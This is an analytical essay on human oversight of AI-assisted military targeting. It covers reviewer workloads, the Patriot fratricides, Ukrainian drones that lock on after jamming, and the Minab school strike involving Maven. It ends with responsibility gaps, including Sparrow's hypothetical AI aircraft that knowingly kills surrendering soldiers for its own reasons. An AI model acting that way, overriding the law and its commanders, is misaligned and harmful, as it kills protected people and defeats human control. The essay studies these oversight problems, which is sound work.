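The same reasoning applies to a proposal in War on the Rocks to use AI as a "live red team", a second program that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The second program could help if it has different data, but if both programs were trained on the same pictures, neither will recognise the drilling rig.

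### Remedies and what they cost

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people should deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust, although the task was planning healthy meals. Judging first is not enough, because the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own experiments gave an answer first and then abandoned it. An army would have to lock the reviewer's first answer, so that the reviewer could not end a disagreement with the machine by switching. The disagreement would instead send the target to someone with fresh evidence.

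The reviewer also knows the software's answer before looking at a picture, because reviewers see only the vehicles that the software has nominated. Mixing in vehicles that the software has classified as harmless would hide the answer. Including one for every four nominations would add 125 hours to the 500 hours of review.

An army can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones. If it adds 50 false nominations to the 1,000 and reviewers stop 15 of them, they are probably catching between a fifth and slightly under half of such errors. Reviewing the 50 takes 25 hours. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. The system must prevent any planted target from being sent to an aircraft. The measured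 rate applies only to the kinds of error the army planted.

A second source is the most effective check for errors that an operator cannot see on the screen. It could be a different sensor, a register of drilling permits or a phone call to someone who knows the area. It has to be independent of the first, since two reports based on the same old record provide only one piece of evidence. Requiring a second source can divert a drone from other work, and it means forgoing some genuine targets for which no second source exists.

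A daily cap on nominations preserves time for each review. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts and spending half an hour on each target can handle 480 nominations a day. The United States and Israel hit an average of about 425 targets a day in Iran, according to the Airwars count that Just Security cites, so a cap of that size would have slowed the opening days much more than the campaign as a whole. But armies review more targets than they strike, so they would need more reviewers than this comparison suggests. Just Security notes that none of the Senate's proposals limits the pace of operations, and that the American military tends to resist such limits.

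Logging refusals, with the reason and the time spent, would help identify reviewers who approve targets without really checking them. If a tenth of nominations are wrong, a reviewer who has approved 1,000 in a row is not checking them. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would require records of the target data, the decision logic and the operators' actions. It would also require systems to alert operators promptly to the quality of the data they rely on. The Senate's version of the yearly defence bill would have personnel trained to question or override AI outputs. Just Security points out that the proposals do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

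A superior can also use the same log to identify and pressure the people who refuse most. Someone outside the targeting chain should therefore hold it and check a sample of both refusals and approvals against what was really there. At the hearing, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment urged the Pentagon to collect such data and asked how far it was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies ethics, warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

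The Pentagon has been losing the means to do this work. In May its inspector general found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who work on civilian harm and ended funding for a platform that managed the data.

### When waiting costs lives

Checking a target can also lead to deaths. A launcher that survives because an officer was still checking it may fire on a city, and a cautious reviewer will reject some real launchers. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 per cent of the 900 correct nominations, 45 genuine targets escape. Kahn and colleagues give an example of people overruling a machine that was right. By their account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and shot the aircraft down.

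Adding reviewers does not shorten the delay, because each target still waits half an hour. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 nominations appear to be launchers about to fire, and 18 of them really are. If every target waits, all 18 fire, and at five deaths each they kill 90 people. The slow reviews prevent 60 wrong strikes, which saves 240 people if each strike would have killed four, as in the case of the rig. The slow reviews are better on these numbers, but if each launcher killed 20 people, 360 people would die because of the wait and the quick reviews would be better.

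An army does not have to spend the same time reviewing all 1,000 targets, because some, such as a radar station or a fuel depot, will be in the same place in half an hour. Two of the 20 urgent targets are wrong, so using the quick review for only those 20 lets through about one more wrong strike than the slow review would. The other 980 still get half an hour of checking. The law of war allows for this difference because it requires the precautions that are feasible, and half an hour of checking is not feasible when an enemy missile is about to be launched.

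If urgent targets get a shorter review, officers under pressure have a reason to call more targets urgent. A commander should have to sign for each exemption from the full review, and someone should check afterwards whether the target was urgent, for example whether a truck was really preparing to fire.

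## Supervising weapons that choose targets after launch

With an autonomous weapon, an officer has no individual target to check before the attack. The officer still decides what type of object the weapon may attack, where and for how long it may search, what should make it stop, and whether to launch it.

Suppose a commander wants drones to hunt for missile launchers in the valley where the drilling crew works. The order could restrict them to launchers within ten square kilometres, between two and three in the morning, and have them turn back if they detect people near a target. These limits resemble those the Red Cross wants written into law, and they make a wrong attack less likely. But the software could still mistake a rig parked there at half past two for a launcher, with the crew asleep in a hut beside it. If the commander knows that crews leave rigs in the valley overnight, the safest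 decision is not to launch, because nobody may get a chance to use that knowledge later.

### Air defence and the Patriot shootings

Armies have the most experience of this kind of control in air defence, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to react. POST, the British Parliament's science office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences.

The US Army's Patriot system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, writes in *Patriot Wars* that its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot watches lower and much busier airspace, so the Army told crews not to use automatic mode when it fielded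 the system in 1984.

Crews used the automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for manual control. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, soldiers at first had no part in decisions to fire, and units later switched to a manual mode. Hawley recalls that the Army still came out of the war trusting the automatic mode too much, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

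Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile crew shot down the second of two British Tornado jets returning to their base in Kuwait, killing both airmen aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

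The Patriot computer classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land happened to meet them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to match the known threat from Iraq. Other failures left the crew with little to set against the symbol:

- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its own crew did not know about.
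- The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal, which all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but they believed a missile was about to hit them. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement.

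Commanders now wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, two batteries and their command centre reported an Iraqi missile near Karbala, and Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

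Accounts differ on what happened next. According to the Post, the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley writes that the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them, but that in automatic mode this made the first available launcher fire. He adds that electromagnetic interference had caused the radar to track a missile that did not exist, and that the Patriot missile then found the jet with its own seeker. The two accounts of the order are compatible if Central Command called the instruction an order to launch because it caused a launch. In Hawley's version, the officer supervising the system did not know, or had forgotten, that this instruction would fire a missile.

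An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered that judgement hindsight. Central Command announced no disciplinary action.

Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, though that was only about one in every 20,000 flights, a rate that might look excellent in a test report. The board recommended giving operators more control.

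The Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission. The rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, but luckily there were no more missiles to shoot down.

A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He argues that people are very poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The US Navy had similar trouble in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed rushed training, failed equipment and miscommunication.

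### Ukraine's drones after the link is lost

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio link between drones and their pilots. A pilot who loses the link cannot approve a target or call off an attack.

The usual remedy is software that locks onto the camera image of a target the pilot has chosen and keeps the drone flying towards it without the pilot. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes such a strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, 20 kilometres away. By then Ukraine had introduced dozens of these systems, some of them in thousands of drones, and maintained that a human must decide on every strike. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance spread among short-range drones in 2025 and in 2026 reached the "middle-strike" drones that attack supply routes far behind the front.

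A person has looked at and judged each of these targets, but cannot revise the judgement after losing the link, for example if an ambulance pulls up beside the tank. The software may also partly choose the target. The pilot who hit the tank said that his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and would move to a car if he had placed his aim point away from it. This corrects his aim if he meant to hit the car, but changes the target if he meant to hit something next to it.

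There is less evidence of software that chooses the target itself. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) summarises an account by Ukraine's defence ministry, in which an operator flies a middle-strike drone to a designated grid and onboard systems take over. They search the video for shapes they have learned to recognise as military equipment, mark a target and steer the drone into it. On this description, the software chooses the target within an area chosen by a person, though it is unclear whether an operator who still has a link can veto the choice. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* describes another Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, as autonomously seeking and striking infantry and 47 preset categories of equipment. Russia's Lancet drones may do something similar,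 but the degree of human involvement is unclear.

Earlier studies found less autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that drones with machine learning still needed an operator's guidance, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, based on more than a dozen interviews, reports that no weapons yet navigate, detect, select and strike without a human pilot, although software for navigation, object recognition and targeting assistance is increasingly common. A researcher in the same article said automatic decision-making was still missing. The ministry's account is more recent and comes from the side that flies the drones,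 but a ministry has reason to make its weapons sound advanced. The account describes how the drones work but does not establish how often they attack targets that no person selected.

Russian troops have painted zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse targeting software. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory was that the drones had locked onto the Latvian site by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. If so, the software chose the intended type of target but in another country. Limiting the area in which a drone can attack should prevent this, but only if the drone can still determine its location.

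### One supervisor and ten drones

When the link works, a person on the loop can stop an attack if there is time to examine it. Suppose one operator supervises ten drones, each carrying several small bombs. Each drone alerts the operator four times an hour that it has found a target, and the operator needs two minutes to judge each alert. Judging all 40 alerts would take 80 minutes, so even an operator who never pauses can examine only 30 an hour, leaving ten unexamined.

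That calculation assumes that alerts can wait. Suppose instead that a drone attacks two minutes after raising an alert unless the operator stops it. Judging an alert takes two minutes, so the operator can finish in time only by starting the moment it arrives. If 40 alerts an hour arrive at random, the operator waits an average of a minute and a half for a new one after finishing the last. The operator therefore examines one alert every three and a half minutes, or about 17 an hour, and the other 23 attacks go ahead unexamined.

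| Drones per operator | Alerts an hour | Examined in time | Unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 40 | 17 | 23 |

With five drones, the operator has only 40 minutes of work an hour and still misses two alerts in five, because many arrive while another is on the screen. If the window shrinks to 90 seconds, the operator cannot finish judging any alert, even with a single drone.

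If one alert in ten is wrong, an operator with ten drones who never makes a mistake would still let through about two wrong attacks an hour, because 23 alerts would go unexamined. An army could prevent these attacks by having the drones hold fire unless the operator approves, but the unexamined alerts would then lapse and about 21 genuine targets would escape each hour.

A second operator helps most if both can take alerts from any drone. They would miss about 11 alerts an hour, compared with 16 if each watched five drones. All these figures are for operators who stay alert, and Hawley's experience gives little reason to expect that they will.

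### Changes of policy in Washington and London

The Pentagon foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor them, according to the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026. That would put more people in the role the Patriot crews had. NDTV quotes another passage warning that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The passage comes from a chapter on the future and does not authorise any weapon, and Directive 3000.09 still requires appropriate human judgement. The doctrine also cautions against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas.

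On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have an initial capability by 1 October. Congress has to authorise such a command, though the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

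The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission does not specify who will choose the targets, since an unmanned drone can still have a remote pilot. But the more drones the military buys, the harder it will be to give each one a pilot. The planners also want the armed services to create careers in robotics, which could give operators the long experience that Hawley found Patriot crews lacked.

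The Financial Times reported in May that British defence ministers were re-examining whether humans should always choose targets. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He said this was consistent with existing policy, with some justification. The policy, published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which does not clearly require a person to choose each one. Computer Weekly reported that the campaign group Drone Wars UK called the ministry's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly forbids removing people from targeting decisions, but that doing so could strain the law on responsibility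 and the protection of civilians.

Britain has since changed government but has not announced that it is dropping the requirement. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had "doubled down" on military AI. In November, Overton (2026) objected in *Autonomous military targeting* that the defence ministry fails to record civilian harm, which would make it hard for the ministry to learn how often such weapons hit the wrong people. The defence minister Luke Pollard has told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must still have human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

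### Judging before launch or judging the person

Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* argues for moving human oversight away from the moment of attack, because fast missiles, jamming and swarms leave no time to assess each threat. The Tornado shooting supports this, since the crew's minute of judgement helped little when they had a symbol and hardly any way to check it. An officer who had narrowed the computer's criteria before the war, with weeks to think, might have saved the aircraft. But planning ahead has its own weakness, because the planners would have had to anticipate a friendly jet with silent identification equipment descending towards a battery that lacked the other codes.

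Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that in close combat on the ground a human must judge the actual person. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour and context to judge which. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 and approved fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. They fired at the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. The story is awkward for his argument, because a human with good information made the mistake. Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions, with a person still making the decision.

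Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. But the Patriot shootings happened in the air, among thousands of friendly flights. Whether a weapon is used in the air or on land matters less than how many other things in the area resemble a target and how quickly a target can stop being one.

An officer can reasonably decide before launch that a weapon may attack an enemy warship, if no civilian ships are likely to be nearby, because the target will still be a warship after an hour's search. But a soldier may surrender ten seconds before a drone arrives, and no officer can judge that in advance. Someone therefore has to judge the individual person as late as possible before the strike. A pilot who picks out a soldier and loses the link two seconds before impact has nearly done this, but an operator who only chose the grid square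 to search has not judged any individual.

Ukraine is short of soldiers, and a drone that turns back whenever Russia jams it will let many attackers through. This is a strong reason to let a drone finish an attack on a tank its pilot has picked out, but a much weaker reason to let software pick out people. A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests the software still missed tanks that human pilots could see. It would probably have more trouble recognising a person's raised hands, which are much smaller than a tank.

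## Investigating a wrong strike: the school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that fly to coordinates people have already chosen, so the mistake came before launch. Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders had reportedly reviewed the target. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report, and most of the public information about those reviews comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

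### The attack and the dead

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the strike happened at around 10:45 a.m., while classes were in session. A few days later, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that US military investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. American forces had been attacking the south of Iran while Israel struck missile sites in the west. Footage also showed a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility, but there is little doubt that US forces carried out the strike.

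The timing of the individual hits is less certain. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. A munitions specialist consulted by Reuters thought the school and the neighbouring military compound were hit at almost the same time. The difference matters because, with a 40-minute gap, someone assessing the first hit might have seen children and stopped the next one.

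The reported death tolls differ and appear to come from Iranian officials and state media. In the first days, Iran's ambassador in Geneva said 150 pupils had died. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and The Philadelphia Inquirer at least 175. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article on the partisan site Crust News, breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.

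Other Iranian figures are higher. In November, Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state media report that relays Iran's Press TV, reported 168 dead, including 123 children. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died, possibly because someone mistook a total of 168 for the number of children.

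The prosecutor's figure is the easiest to check because he or she said who the dead were. An Iranian-American journalist had raised a doubt about the tolls, asking Fox News why boys would have been in what early reports called a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, which suggests that the school taught both.

### A school recorded as a naval base

The school building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that the building was "fenced off" between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One (2026). The school opened in 2016. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* lists features that anyone could have found before the strike, including murals for children on the outer walls, school signs and playgrounds. The school also had a website and appeared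 in Iranian business listings.

The IRGC's navy still used other buildings on the block, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target. A reviewer who asked only whether the IRGC was still at that location would have received a correct but misleading answer. The reviewer would have had to check each building separately to catch the error.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The New Indian Express reports the same, citing Bloomberg. The two accounts may not be independent, since the Los Angeles Times article apparently includes a reply that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave to Bloomberg. The account of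 the analyst's note is plausible, but it relies on unnamed officials, and nobody has published the note.

The analyst needed a way to change the entry, or at least to ask the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) about it. The DIA was responsible for the entry and runs the target database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes, and its automated replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office had already reported long-standing faults in 2020. When asked about them after the strike, the DIA pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

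Old pictures only partly explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. The school had been open for three years by then, and the wall should have been visible. But whoever looked at the picture also needed an earlier one to compare it with, or a reason to look for a school.

### A thousand approvals in a few days

American planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, because the attack came soon after negotiations with Iran collapsed. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault also left less time for each target.

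They used Maven to help rank the targets. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's report, the building was already labelled as an IRGC facility when it entered this process. The target then went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders, and confidence in the label remained high throughout. It is not publicly known what rank Maven gave the building, or whether anyone saw the date of the image on the screen. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public evidence shows that the school was one of them.

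Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound was probably a deliberate target from a list that the United States had built up over decades. The UN's investigators gave a different reason for the attack, finding that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts may be true, if the compound was an old target that became urgent when the report about the commander arrived.

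Several people could still have stopped the strike. Albergotti's sources expected reviewers to look at every target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a closer comparison of satellite images. They did not know whether anyone had requested such a comparison. Under American doctrine, commanders can also use target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but whether anyone did it for the Minab strike is unclear. A lawyer at this stage needed a recent picture of the building, because legal advice based on the label "IRGC facility" could only confirm that such a facility is a lawful target.

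Central Command, which ran the campaign, also had a team that looked for risks to civilians. Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and that nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Over three 12-hour days, ten people could have spent about 22 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. One person would have had about two minutes per target, hardly enough time to find a school's website. The Pentagon's inspector general found similar losses in the wider department.

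The target database showed every reviewer the same wrong label. To catch the error, even ten people would have needed time to search outside the database and enough authority to delay a strike during the most hurried days of the war.

### Was it people or AI?

Many people blamed AI for the strike at first. By mid-March, Albergotti's sources were blaming people for missing changes in satellite images and failing to record a school that an internet search could have found. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, discusses Minab alongside two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. The Pentagon was not yet using its language models then, so armies can make such mistakes without them.

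Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, also blamed the command. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts.

In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had named heavy dependence on AI as one cause, alongside faulty intelligence and old imagery. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This is an unusual form of automation bias, in which the staff mainly treated the absence of a warning as proof that the intelligence had been checked, rather than accepting a wrong answer from the software.

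Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. This is compatible with most of Bloomberg's account, because Maven could have worked as Palantir designed it while officers relied on it for something it did not do. But the reply does not show what Palantir and the Pentagon had told those officers about Maven's limits. If the officers were told plainly in training that the system did not check the age of its sources, they and their superiors have more to explain, but their expectation was understandable if they were led to believe that Maven brought all the relevant intelligence together.

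The explanations therefore conflict less than the headlines do. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it. The software then let far fewer people process far more entries, and may have led them to believe they could safely skip a check. On the reported evidence, the outdated entry was the most basic failure, because without it neither haste nor trust in Maven would have put this school on the list. But any large database will contain some wrong entries, so an army that speeds up its targeting must also speed up its checks.

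Bloomberg's source said that Palantir had since built tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps, which could well have flagged the school at Minab. This check would miss unlisted schools, and an enemy could add fake schools to a public map to protect its bases, so a person would still have to investigate each warning. A tool like this may also make officers more inclined to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike.

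### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, photographs and videos. It is not a court, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, but prosecutors can use its findings.

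The mission found that the building was clearly identifiable as a school, and it found no evidence of any military use. It said the United States aimed at the building without updating its database or confirming that the building was a military objective. In the mission's view, this "went beyond mere negligence", because the United States acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission called this conduct reckless and the attack indiscriminate.

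The first part of this argument is strong, because outsiders could check the murals, signs and playgrounds, and these make it hard to claim that the attackers took every feasible precaution. But Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, wrote that the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case" for its conclusion about war crimes.

The claim about awareness most needs more support. Signs visible to anyone prove that the attackers could have known about the school, but not that they did. Bloomberg's sources said the reviewers were highly confident that the site was military. If so, the reviewers may have been careless without being aware of any substantial risk. But confidence that comes from not looking is a poor excuse, and a commander who knew that the entry was years old and that nobody had vetted it could hardly have thought the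 risk negligible.

The mission also attributes awareness to "the US", although knowledge was scattered among many people. The analyst who knew in 2019 that the site had changed presumably didn't know that anyone would attack it seven years later, and the commander who knew about the attack had, on the available accounts, never heard of the analyst. Their combined knowledge may be enough to hold a state responsible. But to convict a person of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to show what that person knew on the day, and the evidence for that is in files that the Pentagon has not released. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) still had to judge the strike's legality from "the available evidence" in November.

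### The American response

Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. But in March, President Trump said that in his opinion Iran had done it. Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it". By June, Trump was saying that mistakes happen in war and that nobody had done it on purpose.

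The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. That is a fair reason, but if the Pentagon wanted to understand those failures, it is odd that by early July it had not requested the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Another official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation, blocked anyone from looking into it".

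In September the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. A month later Bloomberg reported that it had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. There was no public sign of the report by late November.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and the State Department said it did not consider the report credible. A White House spokeswoman said Iran was the only party in the conflict that had committed war crimes. None of these replies addressed the evidence about the building.

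Members of Congress have had little more success in getting answers. Six Democratic senators demanded an explanation in March, and two senators wrote again in July. On 9 November, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. Common Dreams' *'A Threat to the Constitution'* (2026) reports that Massie accused Hegseth of dismantling rules meant to protect civilians and argued that this had led to the strike on the school. House Republicans blocked the measure, according to CBS News' *Why did Hegseth face an impeachment push?*

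Most recently, Iran's vice president for legal affairs said in November that Iran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik. Some lawsuits had been filed and others were still being registered. Iran was also considering going to the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. These claims come through Iranian and Russian state media, which do not name the European countries.

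### The records an inquiry needs

Most of the open questions about Minab concern what particular people saw and did in the days before the strike. Investigators interviewed them, but an inquiry also needs records made at the time. People who approved hundreds of targets in a few days may not remember a particular one, or may remember it differently now that they know it was a school.

The most important evidence is a copy of what each reviewer's screen showed. If it showed an image dated 2019, the reviewer had a reason to ask for a newer one. If it showed only a label and a place in the ranking, investigators should question the people who designed the display and those who accepted it.

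Investigators also need the data and software as they were on the day of the strike. The database entry should come with its history, including who last confirmed it and on what evidence. Palantir has since changed Maven, so an investigator who opened the Minab file in the current version might see a warning that reviewers did not see in February, and wrongly conclude that they had ignored it. Manuals and training material from the time would help show whether staff had any good reason to expect such warnings.

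A log should record how long each person had the file open and how many other files they handled on the same shift. A lawyer who missed the wall after spending 20 minutes on the school made a different mistake from one who had only 30 seconds, and in the second case the person who set the pace bears more of the responsibility.

Investigators should also be able to see which alternatives people considered. The missiles hit mid-morning on a Saturday, when Iranian children are in class. An attack before dawn would probably have spared nearly all the children at the school, even with the wrong label in the database. The planners may have needed surprise or believed that the commander would soon leave, or they may never have discussed the hour because they did not think there were children nearby. Without a record of the discussion, investigators have to rely on explanations people give after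 learning the result.

Records should also include doubts, even those that had no effect. The analyst's note is the best example. An inquiry should find out who could read it, whether anyone did, and how many similar notes remain in tools with no link to the target database.

Central Command should not be the only holder of these records, because its own decisions are under investigation. A copy could go automatically to the inspector general, who could open it after a suspected wrong strike without the command's permission. Much of the records' content would have to stay secret, but the Pentagon could publish the sequence of decisions, the age of the data and the time spent on the review without revealing how it obtained its intelligence.

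The same records would also help investigators find unreported mistakes. Outsiders learned about the error at Minab because so many children died there. If another outdated entry led to a missile strike on an empty warehouse that morning, the Pentagon may still count it as a successful strike on a military target. Investigators could search the files of all 1,000 or more targets from the first day for entries that nobody had checked since 2019, and compare each with a picture taken just before the attack.

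## Holding operators and commanders responsible

An inquiry into a wrong strike can establish who saw which image, and for how long, without settling whom to blame. Some philosophers think that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, nobody may be to blame. Matthias (2004) named this worry in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Society could give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility will sometimes fail.

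### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the worry into a case against autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not made a mistake. It knows that the soldiers are surrendering and has its reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers whom to try instead:

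- A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people without this treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died.
- The programmers are to blame only if they were careless. They may have warned the buyer of the risk, and a machine that learns makes choices they could neither predict nor control. Parents do not answer for what their children do after leaving home.
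- The commander's orders influence the machine but do not determine what it does, so blaming the commander is also unfair.
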